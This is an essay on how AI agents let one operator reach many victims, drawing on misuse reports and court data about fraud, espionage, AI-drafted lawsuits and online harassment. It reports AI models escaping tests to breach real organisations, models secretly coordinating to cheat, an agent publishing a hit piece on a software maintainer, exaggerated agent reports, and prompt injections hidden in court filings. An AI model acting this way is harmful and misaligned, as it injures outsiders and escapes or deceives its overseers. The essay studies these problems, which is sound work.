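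Criminals have tailored break-ins in the same way. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and investigates customers who misuse it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. Claude read each victim's stolen financial records to suggest a ransom and wrote a note that quoted the victim's figures. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. A human extortionist could have done this to any one of the victims, but OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that the operation would once have taken a team of sophisticated people.

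In September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers had about 30 targets and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one stage, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

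Those shares also limit the gain. If a person still has to do 10–20% of the work on every target, one operator can handle at most five to ten times as many targets as before, however many agents are running. That would be enough to overwhelm a detective squad, but it is a much smaller increase than the move from letters to email brought.

Newer cases involve more targets and less supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several from December 2025 to August 2026. A French-speaking political hacker, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using one approach with small adjustments for each. Another group broke into a single software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents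 did nearly all the work in a related theft, but the number of victims in the supplier case was due as much to the supplier holding many customers' data as to AI.

None of these cases shows how many victims the same people would have reached without AI. Anthropic believes the campaigns would otherwise have needed teams, and the pace makes that plausible, but there is no comparison group. The company also sees only its own customers and says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

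### Keeping up the conversation

Many frauds begin with a mass message and then slow to the pace of a human conversation. The classic example is the email that promises a share of a dead official's fortune. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that the scammer's main burden is dealing with the people who reply, because some of them take up hours of the scammer's time before realising it is a scam.

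In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that a ridiculous story helps scammers because it discourages nearly everyone except the most gullible. A believable story would attract thousands of cautious people who drop out before paying. If agents can handle replies for a few cents each, scammers can afford to tell a more believable story and talk to the doubters. This is a prediction, since nobody has measured whether scam emails have become more believable for this reason.

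One operator can already use AI to hold conversations with thousands of people. Anthropic found that a China-based company had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep talking. The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated, and they stayed in character even in some conversations where the user mentioned a serious illness.

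Claude generated about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At 30 seconds each, people would have needed nearly 20,000 hours to type them, or two weeks' work for about 245 full-time employees. But about a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who made the live video calls and followed users on social media because the AI personas couldn't. If AI video becomes good enough to pass in a live call, the company could presumably do without most of those workers.

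The total losses are unknown, and small payments for fake companionship may harm each victim less than a drained bank account would. But the scheme fits the gap in Herley's framework exactly, because it gave personal attention to people who each brought in only a few dollars.

### One operator behind many names

An institution that counts offences by account or name needs each name to correspond to a person. Agents make it easier to break that link because they can create a history and a writing style for each false identity and answer its messages.

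North Korea has for years placed remote workers in foreign technology companies under false names to earn money for its weapons programmes. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described workers who used Claude to invent their careers, pass job interviews and then do the job. Many seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it. Anthropic thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once, though it gives no count. The regime could previously send out only as many workers as its universities could train, and AI removed that limit. AI may therefore have increased both the number of offenders and the number of jobs each can hold.

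Operators can also hide their identities from AI companies. The French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Separately, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. The traffic quickly moved to another set of accounts. Operators have also used AI personas on social media, but the recorded campaigns have mostly attracted few genuine readers.

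### Harm that the operator did not intend

An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, unlike a spam program, which sends what its owner wrote. Some of the agent's steps may harm people the operator never had in mind. One agent published an attack on the reputation of a volunteer software maintainer. The most serious incidents so far happened inside the companies that build the agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 30 July Anthropic said its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The models were being tested and were supposed to stay within the tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes them as acting on their own.

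Days later, on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped their tests, and the UK government's AI safety laboratory reported that an agent had faked identities to plant malware. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the newly disclosed agents broke into a real website. The British evaluation involved agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

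The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of models taking a test of their hacking skills set up a hidden message board and traded ideas about how to cheat, and that no one at OpenAI noticed for weeks. If specialists can miss this in their own laboratory, a small business that rents a dozen agents is unlikely to do better.

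These incidents support only limited conclusions, because the known victims are few and at least some of the agents had been told to hack something, which most people don't ask an agent to do. The companies also came forward, could be identified at once and had the money to pay for damage. A court would have a harder case with an operator who didn't come forward, was hard to identify, couldn't pay and honestly did not know what the agents were doing. Longer sentences and the threat of arrest do little to deter someone who doesn't know an offence is taking place.

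### Reasons to expect less

Most of the recorded criminal use of AI improves existing schemes. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was building attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI-written spam, which was better worded but used no better strategy. Anthropic says that no operation depended on an entirely new technique, even in the more dramatic cases of 2026. Defences against stolen passwords and unpatched software therefore still work if people apply them quickly enough.

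The scale is also far below that of the older technologies. The dating apps' personas talked to about 25,000 people in two weeks, while a small part of the Storm botnet sent about 350 million emails in under a month. Nobody has documented a fleet that ran tailored frauds against millions of people. Anthropic expects AI to make marginal targets worth attacking and to encourage operations that have more victims and give each one less human attention. Its cases are consistent with that forecast, but they do not measure how common such operations are.

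Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Many mules do not know they are helping a thief, and each is useful only once or twice before the bank reverses the transfers. Herley concluded that the supply of mules, not passwords, limited this kind of theft. He cited reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. AI agents that steal ten times as many passwords would mostly lower that price further.

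The argument is persuasive for bank theft but weaker for the schemes that have used agents at scale. The extortionist of 2025 demanded Bitcoin, which the victim sends directly and no bank can reverse, though Anthropic does not report how many of the 17 organisations paid. The dating apps charged their users through ordinary-looking in-app purchases. In both schemes the victim was to make the payment, so the operator needed no mules. The dating company did depend on app stores and payment processors, the kind of chokepoints that hurt sellers of counterfeit software, and it had designed its apps to hide some payment arrangements from the stores' reviewers.

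Agents also make mistakes. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This is little reassurance, because the models have improved a great deal since then. By 2026 Anthropic described operations in which agents worked against several victims for hours or days with very little supervision.

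Defenders have agents too. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to examine evidence from the espionage campaign, and security teams can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Mass attacks have always been easier to detect because a message sent to millions of people soon reaches someone who reports it. Tailored attacks reveal less because each victim sees something different. One Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it whenever a product detected it. This makes sharing warning signs much less useful.

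The AI company may have the best view of any defender, because it can see many of a fleet's actions in one place, and it can cut them all off together. Anthropic says it mapped the espionage campaign and banned its accounts within ten days. But an operator can return under new names, steal a customer's access key or switch to a model that runs on the operator's own computers. After Anthropic banned one platform that resold access to its models, the people behind it returned within days.

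## Courts that hear one case at a time

An AI company can close an operator's accounts within days, but only a court can imprison the operator or order compensation. Courts usually make those decisions case by case, which gets harder as each offender reaches more people and more victims seek a remedy. Court filings can also be used to cause harm, because anyone who is sued has to respond or risk losing by default, even if the claim is nonsense. A person who can file hundreds of cases can therefore cause hundreds of people trouble and expense.

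### The work behind one judgment

A victim of online fraud who decides to sue first has to find out who the fraudster is and arrange service of process, the formal delivery of court papers that gives a defendant notice and a chance to reply. Each side can then demand evidence and file motions, which a judge has to read and decide, sometimes after a hearing. If the victim wins, the court issues a judgment for a sum of money, but the victim still has to track down the fraudster's wages, bank accounts or property and go back to court for an order to take them.

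AI can draft court papers in minutes but helps much less with the other steps. Congress has authorised 677 federal district judgeships. Jacob's *Weaponized Courts* estimates that each judge should see around 900 active cases a year, which leaves just over two hours per case in a 2,000-hour working year. Only Congress can create more judgeships, and its last comprehensive expansion was in 1990, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026).

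Small losses rarely justify all this work. A typical state court charges roughly $200 to open a civil case, over four times what the buyer lost in Brenner's Beanie Baby example. Small-claims courts charge less, but the buyer would still have to find the seller, who may live in another state.

### One defendant with many victims

Courts can handle an offender with a million victims through a class action, provided someone can find the offender and the offender can pay. A few victims sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. An American judge first checks that the group is large, that its claims raise common questions and that the representatives' claims are typical. In most cases about money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. One trial or settlement then binds every member who hasn't opted out, so the court doesn't have to decide separately for each of them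 whether the defendant broke the law.

Multidistrict litigation is for victims who have each filed their own case. A panel of federal judges can transfer related cases from across the country to one judge, who handles the evidence and motions for all of them. Both sides usually learn what the claims are worth from a few test trials, and most of the other cases then settle.

One federal district in Florida received 196,000 pro se filings in the 2020 fiscal year, over 1,400 times its usual number. At 900 cases per judge, the filings would have occupied nearly 220 judges for a year. They were almost certainly claims that 3M's earplugs had failed to protect soldiers' hearing, and a single judge was managing those claims. 3M tried to move them into a subsidiary's bankruptcy, but a court dismissed that case, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $6 billion.

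Combining claims can attract weak ones. Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* describes a screening order that some judges use in mass injury cases. Each plaintiff must produce preliminary evidence of an injury and its cause by a deadline or risk dismissal. Critics say that judges use these orders inconsistently and that the orders can burden people whose claims are genuine.

Class actions may work poorly against tailored fraud, even when the operator is rich and easy to find. The drafters of the modern American class action rule warned in 1966 that a fraud case may be unsuitable if the offender told victims materially different things. An agent fleet can invent a new lie for each victim, whereas a spammer sends everyone the same one. Multidistrict litigation requires the cases to have less in common and could bring them before one judge, but each victim would have to file a claim.

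### More plaintiffs without lawyers

The best evidence on how AI is affecting the number of lawsuits concerns pro se litigants, people who represent themselves. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million U.S. federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. They excluded prisoners' cases and mass litigation such as the Florida claims.

| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
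| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all the growth in pro se cases, in which at least one side has no lawyer, came from plaintiffs, who filed about twice as many in 2025 as their yearly average for 2015–2022. The number of cases with a pro se defendant fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat, so most of the extra pro se cases were probably additions to the total. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task at the start is to write a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which demand specialist work throughout. In all but six states, pro se filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total from before AI.

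The cases also generated more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the motions, responses, orders and other items on a case's official record) in the 54 of 94 districts with full data. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The average pro se case had 38% more entries, which implies about 87% more cases. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

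Courts have so far kept up. The share of pro se cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63% of those cases after AI arrived, compared with 60% before. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial AI-text detector. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. It is also not the rate among pro se litigants, because the sample includes complaints by lawyers and under-represents pro se ones.

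None of this proves that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to the same tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect.

### How AI-assisted complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same change. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. Their share had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

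Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 pro se complaints for three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that language models overuse. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he subtracted their share as a baseline. Among later complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the share with high scores was 13.9% after that subtraction.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the unflagged ones. Among cases that had ended, however, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. This is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed, because flagged complaints are a minority and a gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

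Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots have weakened two filters on lawsuits. Drafting a complaint used to take enough work to discourage people with poor claims, and a lawyer might have told them they would lose. A chatbot does most of the drafting and tends to agree with its user.

Those filters also stopped people with reasonable claims. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who believed four universities had rejected his son because of race. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and in August 2026 one of the suits partly survived a motion to dismiss.

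### Other explanations for the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglected the economy. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind are sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But those people are defendants, while the growth in pro se litigation is among plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of pro se litigants with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which one would not expect if poverty were driving the growth. Hardship can still lead people to sue, as when workers believe their employer fired them illegally.

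Pro se filings appear to have risen in hard times before. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's own data as showing a 42% increase between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts also told Law360 Pulse of a rise during the Great Recession, and the publication cites federal court data showing an increase of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Both increases are well below the 79% by which the 2025 total exceeded the average before AI.

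Georgetown Law also points to the federal government's retreat from enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, so people may have sued because no agency would do it for them. This could explain the jump of 10,000 cases in 2025, but not the growth in 2023 and 2024.

The response is right that AI detectors can be unreliable and that this one's published benchmark did not include legal documents. However, the detector was also run on 800 older complaints, which are legal text, and it wrongly flagged only one. It may still miss edited AI writing, in which case the true share is higher than 18%.

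AI probably caused part of the rise, given the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints. Nobody knows how large that part is, because nobody has shown which cases people would have filed without AI.

Even if AI caused all the growth, most of it would come from many people each filing a case, so it would not show that one person can now file at scale. Shah and Levy's preliminary check of surnames suggests that repeat filing has also increased, but by much less. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared before, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. Limiting how many cases one person may bring would barely affect these new plaintiffs.

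### Tribunals in Britain and Australia

The UK evidence is mostly a warning from a senior judge. In February 2026 Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that almost every person without a lawyer was using AI. He expected many more civil, family and tribunal claims, because AI can turn a pile of documents into an arguable claim for free. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, reply that it is not yet clear whether, where or how far AI is raising caseloads.

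According to its published figures, Australia's Fair Work Commission, a workplace tribunal, normally received a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023. It received around 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, called AI the only reasonable explanation for the increase. The figures alone cannot establish that, since changes in employment or the law can also increase claims.

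Unlike the American federal courts, the commission has started to take longer over its cases. Among other responses, it asks people on its forms whether they used AI. Arbel considers such questions pointless because so many people will use AI that judges will learn nothing from the answers, just as they would learn nothing from asking whether people had used a search engine.

### Companies that sue in bulk

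Some plaintiffs filed lawsuits in very large numbers long before AI. Georgetown Law says a handful of companies bring most predatory consumer debt lawsuits, hoping to win by default. Many defendants never respond, sometimes because they cannot afford a lawyer even though they have a good defence. The court can then enter judgment without hearing any argument, so a system designed to hear each case individually can still process huge numbers of these suits.

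The cost of suing still protects people with small debts. Arbel reports that professional debt buyers seldom sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000. Suppose a suit costs a debt buyer $200, including a $100 court fee, and the buyer recovers the whole debt in 40% of cases. The buyer breaks even on a debt of $500. If AI cuts the total cost to $120, the threshold falls to $300. It cannot fall below $250 while the fee stays at $100, so the fee protects some debtors even as drafting becomes almost free.

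Many of these claims are valid, and a creditor is entitled to sue. The people harmed are those who owed nothing or had already paid, and who lost because they did not appear in court. Class actions help them only indirectly. Debtors can sometimes sue together when a collector breaks consumer law, but someone first has to notice the pattern across thousands of separate cases.

### Vexatious litigants

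A vexatious litigant repeatedly brings baseless cases, often to harass someone. Jacob describes people who have brought dozens, hundreds or even thousands. Jonathan Lee Riches, a convicted fraudster whose targets included Plato and the Eiffel Tower, brought over 5,000 cases without modern AI, many of them from prison.

Far fewer filings can do more damage when they all have the same target. In Connecticut, a man filed more than 56 motions and nine restraining-order applications against the mother of his child, along with complaints and appeals. She said the litigation cost her over $515,000, and she lost her job because of the constant hearings. An agent could prepare that many filings in an afternoon, but she would still need a lawyer to answer them and time off work to attend court.

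A judge who hears one case may not know that it is part of a campaign. A California court once declared a man a vexatious litigant after he brought hundreds of disability-access claims against businesses. His claims had merit individually, but the court decided that together they were a scheme to extract settlements. A court can also mistake legitimate claims for a scheme, since a disabled person who meets many illegal barriers may have good reason to sue many businesses.

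Fines do little to stop such people, because many cannot pay and others move to a new court. Courts therefore use pre-filing orders, which require a named person to get permission before starting a case. The British Parliament authorized such orders in the Vexatious Actions Act of 1896, after Alexander Chaffers had brought 48 lawsuits. According to Jacob, only twelve American states have laws specifically about vexatious litigants. Most of those states publish lists of names, and a court can also require a person on the list to put up money before suing.

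Canada's federal courts use section 40 of the Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Act* (2003), which works in four steps:

1. Someone, usually a target of the litigation, applies for an order with the consent of the Attorney General of Canada.
2. The applicant has to prove that the person has persistently brought vexatious proceedings or has conducted a case in a vexatious way. The Federal Court of Appeal requires proof on a balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.
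3. The court orders the person not to start new cases, or continue existing ones, without its permission.
4. Court staff check for that permission and reject the person's documents if it is missing.

The order regulates access to the court but does not end it, as the appeal court stressed in *Canada c. Olumide* (2018). A person with a genuine new grievance can still ask for permission.

### An order against one former employee

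In April 2026 the Federal Court made such an order against Munchang Choi, a former marine surveyor (Khan, 2026, *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions*). His employer, Lloyd's Register, had dismissed him in March 2023. Canadian Lawyer's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* lists proceedings before courts and agencies in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, nearly all about his discipline and dismissal. He recovered $6,838 in vacation pay, but all the proceedings that the court counted as decided on their merits had failed.

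One of Choi's filings cited a case that did not exist. He told the Federal Court that he had used AI only for drafting and preliminary research, and that the citation was his own mistake. The court removed the filing from its record and ordered him to pay $500. When it later declared him a vexatious litigant, it awarded Lloyd's Register only $3,000 in costs. The judge noted that Choi had disclosed a serious mental illness, and thought a large award would be unlikely to change his behaviour if the illness was causing it.

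Lloyd's Register applied for the order in February 2025 and waited about 14 months for it. By then, Choi's first complaints were more than three years old. The order covers only the Federal Court, not the foreign tribunals or the Federal Court of Appeal, where one of his cases was pending. Similarly, until 2016, FBI warrants against botnets were usually valid only in the district where they were issued.

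An order can also lead to more litigation. Parvinder Singh Sandhu, a former immigration consultant, had fought his professional regulator for over two years, according to Law360 Canada's *CIVIL PROCEDURE* (2026). He appealed after the Federal Court declared him a vexatious litigant, and three judges heard the appeal in March 2026.

These orders bind a named person because the court is restricting that person's rights and has to justify the restriction by that person's conduct. Court staff can also check filings against the name. An order against an operator would cover anything filed in the operator's name, whether a person or a fleet of agents wrote it. It would be much harder to enforce if the agents filed under invented names or recruited other people to sue. The operator would eventually have to come forward to collect any money, but not if the only aim was harassment.

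Nobody knows how much vexatious litigation these measures have prevented. Jacob notes that the United States has no uniform system for identifying vexatious litigants, so there is not even a reliable count of them.

### Fees, limits and AI in the judge's office

Filing fees discourage volume more reliably than fines because the court collects them in advance. At the federal rate of $405, Riches's 5,000 lawsuits would have cost about $2 million. But courts waive the fee for people who cannot afford it, and a higher fee without waivers would exclude poor people with good claims. Arbel cites an estimate that 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States every year.

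A limit based on past conduct is more precise. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, prisoners generally lose the fee waiver after courts have dismissed three of their cases as frivolous, malicious or legally baseless. A similar rule for other litigants would not affect first-time filers, and Jacob suggests extending parts of the Act beyond prisons. The Act also made prisoners pay the fee in instalments and complete the prison's complaints process before suing. Prisoners' lawsuits fell by about 43% between 1995 and 2001, but the remaining cases succeeded less often than before. If the Act had screened out mainly bad claims, the success rate should have risen.

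Courts can also demand more from each complaint. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has had to give enough facts to make the claim plausible. Arbel argues that this requirement works partly by making plaintiffs put in effort at the start, which people with hopeless claims are less willing to do. AI removes most of that effort. Judges do not seem easily fooled so far, since 47.8% of Cohen-Sasson's flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. But judges still have to read a complaint to see that it is weak.

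Arbel expects courts to respond to a flood of cases by raising fees, tightening standards or narrowing people's rights, which would leave less justice for the litigants who finally get into court. More money would help, but even moving the entire $2.7 billion legal aid budget to the federal courts would raise their funding by only about 30%. He therefore proposes that courts themselves use AI to summarise each document as it arrives, extract the key passages and answer judges' questions, such as whether a brief mentions the time limit for suing.

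Arbel compares such a system to a diligent lawyer of middling ability who is always on call. The system can invent facts, so the judge would have to check anything important and would remain responsible for the decision. Shah and Levy report that current guidance prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, but summaries and searches don't involve drafting opinions. They would save reading time but wouldn't make it easier to find a defendant or collect a judgment.

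Using AI to recommend which cases to dismiss would be riskier. In Shah and Levy's data, about 76% of the pro se cases that closed quickly after AI arrived ended in dismissal or defeat. A program that recommended rejecting every pro se case would match those outcomes about three times in four, but it would fail everyone who had a claim worth settling. Overall accuracy would therefore be a poor measure of such a system, and courts would need to measure how many good claims it rejects.

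Litigants can also try to manipulate the software. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge found prompt injections, which are text that an AI system might follow as instructions, in a self-represented plaintiff's filings. At least one was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule, according to Mealey's *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (2026). Two months earlier, the state's judges had begun requiring everyone, including people without lawyers, to verify citations and evidence produced by AI or risk losing the case (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

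The judge responded by withdrawing the plaintiff's right to file electronically in the case. The plaintiff can presumably still file on paper, which takes more time and effort per document even if AI writes every word. The restriction applies only to this plaintiff, and the judge imposed it only after someone had found the hidden instructions.

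## Libel law and the publisher with many victims

Someone can harm hundreds of people without using the courts, by posting accusations about them online for free. The main remedy is libel law, which covers false written statements that damage a person's reputation. It developed around books and newspapers.

Newspapers fit the assumption that each offender harms few people. The victims of a libel are the people it is about, and even a newspaper with a million readers defamed few people at a time, since reporters had to write each article and an editor had to approve it. The publisher also had a known address and enough money to pay damages, so a victim knew whom to sue and could expect to collect. A person who posts accusations anonymously may have no findable address and no money, and with AI agents may not have to write the posts.

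### What each victim has to prove

The details vary from place to place. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case about an AI chatbot, lists five elements:

1. The statement is defamatory, which roughly means that it would lower the plaintiff's reputation.
2. The defendant published it to at least one other person.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
4. The person who received it would understand its defamatory meaning.
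5. It caused injury. For some accusations, such as a serious crime, many courts presume this.

American plaintiffs must also prove fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In England and Canada, a defendant who argues that a statement is true has to prove it, which helps plaintiffs. But since 2014, plaintiffs in England and Wales have had to show that the statement caused serious harm to their reputation or was likely to.

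If one person defames 300 people in 300 different posts, a court may have to go through the elements of libel 300 times. The author spends a few minutes on each post, but each victim has to find the post, file a lawsuit, and produce evidence about their own life.

The single publication rule, which most American states follow, treats every copy of one edition as a single publication, so a plaintiff cannot bring a separate claim for each reader. English law used to lack such a rule, so in 1849 the Duke of Brunswick was able to win a claim over a 17-year-old newspaper article after sending a servant to buy a back issue. American courts generally apply the rule to web pages too, so the time limit for suing, often one or two years, starts when the page goes up.

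The rule treats a post as one publication however many people read it, but it does not combine claims from different victims or over different posts. Someone who rewrites one accusation for 50 websites has probably made 50 publications. A chatbot that composes a new answer for every user may make a new publication each time. The rule can also hurt a victim who discovers a page three years after it was posted, because the right to sue may have expired even though the page still appears in search results.

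### Stopping the next post

Damages compensate a victim for a post that has appeared. To prevent the next one, the victim needs an injunction, and courts have long been reluctant to ban speech. Since 1891 English courts have generally refused to stop publication before trial if the defendant intends to prove the statement true. In 1931 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges close scandal-mongering newspapers. Many American courts will now forbid a defendant to repeat a particular statement after a trial has shown it to be false. Such an order may be enough against someone with a single grievance, but it does not cover a new accusation against somebody else.

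Victims who cannot find or stop the author often try to hold the website liable. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually prevents this by protecting internet platforms from liability for content that their users create (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The platform has to show that it provides an online service, that somebody else created the content, and that the plaintiff is trying to treat the platform as the content's publisher. Snap, Apple and Verizon relied on those points in a 2025 case in Delaware Superior Court, and the judge dismissed the claims against them.

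The immunity applies even after a victim complains. In 1995 someone posted an advertisement on AOL, then a leading online service, for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. It gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. At one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement, but more appeared. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Zeran could not sue AOL. It reasoned that if a company were liable for any post it left up after a complaint, it would have to investigate every complaint, and would find it easier to delete the post.

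Winning against the author does not necessarily get the post removed either. A San Francisco lawyer, Dawn Hassell, won a libel judgment over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp to delete them. California's Supreme Court overturned that order in 2018 because of Section 230.

### *Caplan v. Atas*

Canadian courts tried nearly every tool they had against one person, Nadire Atas. Foster & Company's *Caplan v Atas, 2021 ONSC 670* reports that she lost her job as a real estate agent in the 1990s and began harassing people by letter, and later by email and on the internet. Her targets included her former employer, lawyers who had acted against her in mortgage disputes, and their relatives and associates. Torys' *Ontario recognizes tort of online harassment* reports up to 150 victims.

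Four groups of victims sued. One judge of the Ontario Superior Court decided the four actions together in 2021, so he could consider thousands of posts as a single campaign. Many of the posts were anonymous, but their consistent pattern and the plaintiffs' extensive evidence persuaded him that Atas was responsible. He found most of the posts defamatory. The rest were abuse that made no factual claim, which libel law does not cover.

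By then, the courts had tried several ways to stop her. They had declared her a vexatious litigant and jailed her for 74 days for contempt of court. When injunctions protected particular people, she began attacking their siblings and children. She declared bankruptcy just before the hearing, which would have paused the case if the plaintiffs had kept asking for money, so they dropped those claims. Damages could not deter her because she was judgment-proof.

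The judge concluded that libel law gave the victims some recourse but could not stop her, and recognised a new tort (a civil wrong that people can sue over) of internet harassment. A plaintiff has to prove three things:

- The defendant maliciously or recklessly communicated in a way so extreme that it went beyond all possible bounds of decency.
- The defendant intended to cause fear, anxiety or emotional upset, or to attack the plaintiff's dignity.
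- The plaintiff suffered that kind of harm.

The tort covers abuse that is neither true nor false, and it lets a court consider a campaign as a whole. Unlike an older tort of inflicting mental suffering, it does not require the plaintiff to prove a visible illness. But the defendant's conduct must be very serious to qualify, partly to protect free speech. McMillan's *Cyber Justice* notes that Ontario's Court of Appeal had recently refused to create a general tort of harassment.

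The court also permanently banned Atas from posting about the plaintiffs, her other victims, or their families and business associates. The ban covered relatives because she had a habit of switching targets. The judge transferred title to the existing posts to the plaintiffs so that they could have the posts removed themselves. He chose this over ordering Atas to delete them because she had already shown that she would not obey (Stewart McKelvey's *Ontario Superior Court recognizes new tort of internet harassment*).

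This remedy required the websites' cooperation, but not Atas's cooperation or money. A site that lets authors delete their own posts might accept the plaintiffs as the posts' new owners, but one that refuses its own users' deletion requests could refuse theirs too, and an American site could rely on Section 230. The plaintiffs also had to deal with each site separately.

Canadian courts have since disagreed about the tort. Later in 2021, the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court, said that the province did not recognise a tort of harassment. In 2023 an Alberta judge went further than Ontario and recognised a general tort, covering harassment online or offline, in a case about a Calgary mayoral candidate who had used his online show to attack a public health inspector. The Alberta test is easier to meet because it covers repeated behaviour that the defendant should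 have known was unwelcome. The judge awarded $650,000, including $100,000 for harassment. Neither case involved a defendant who reached more people than Atas.

There were 150 victims over more than 20 years, or about seven new ones a year. The legal system took two decades to respond adequately to someone working at that pace, largely by hand.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account run by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up the program. According to Willison (2026), the task was labelled a "good first issue", and Shambaugh rejected the change because the project reserves such tasks for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

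Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed to him quotations that an AI tool had invented. After he complained, the site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised. He knew whom to contact at Ars Technica, but for several days he did not know who was running the agent.

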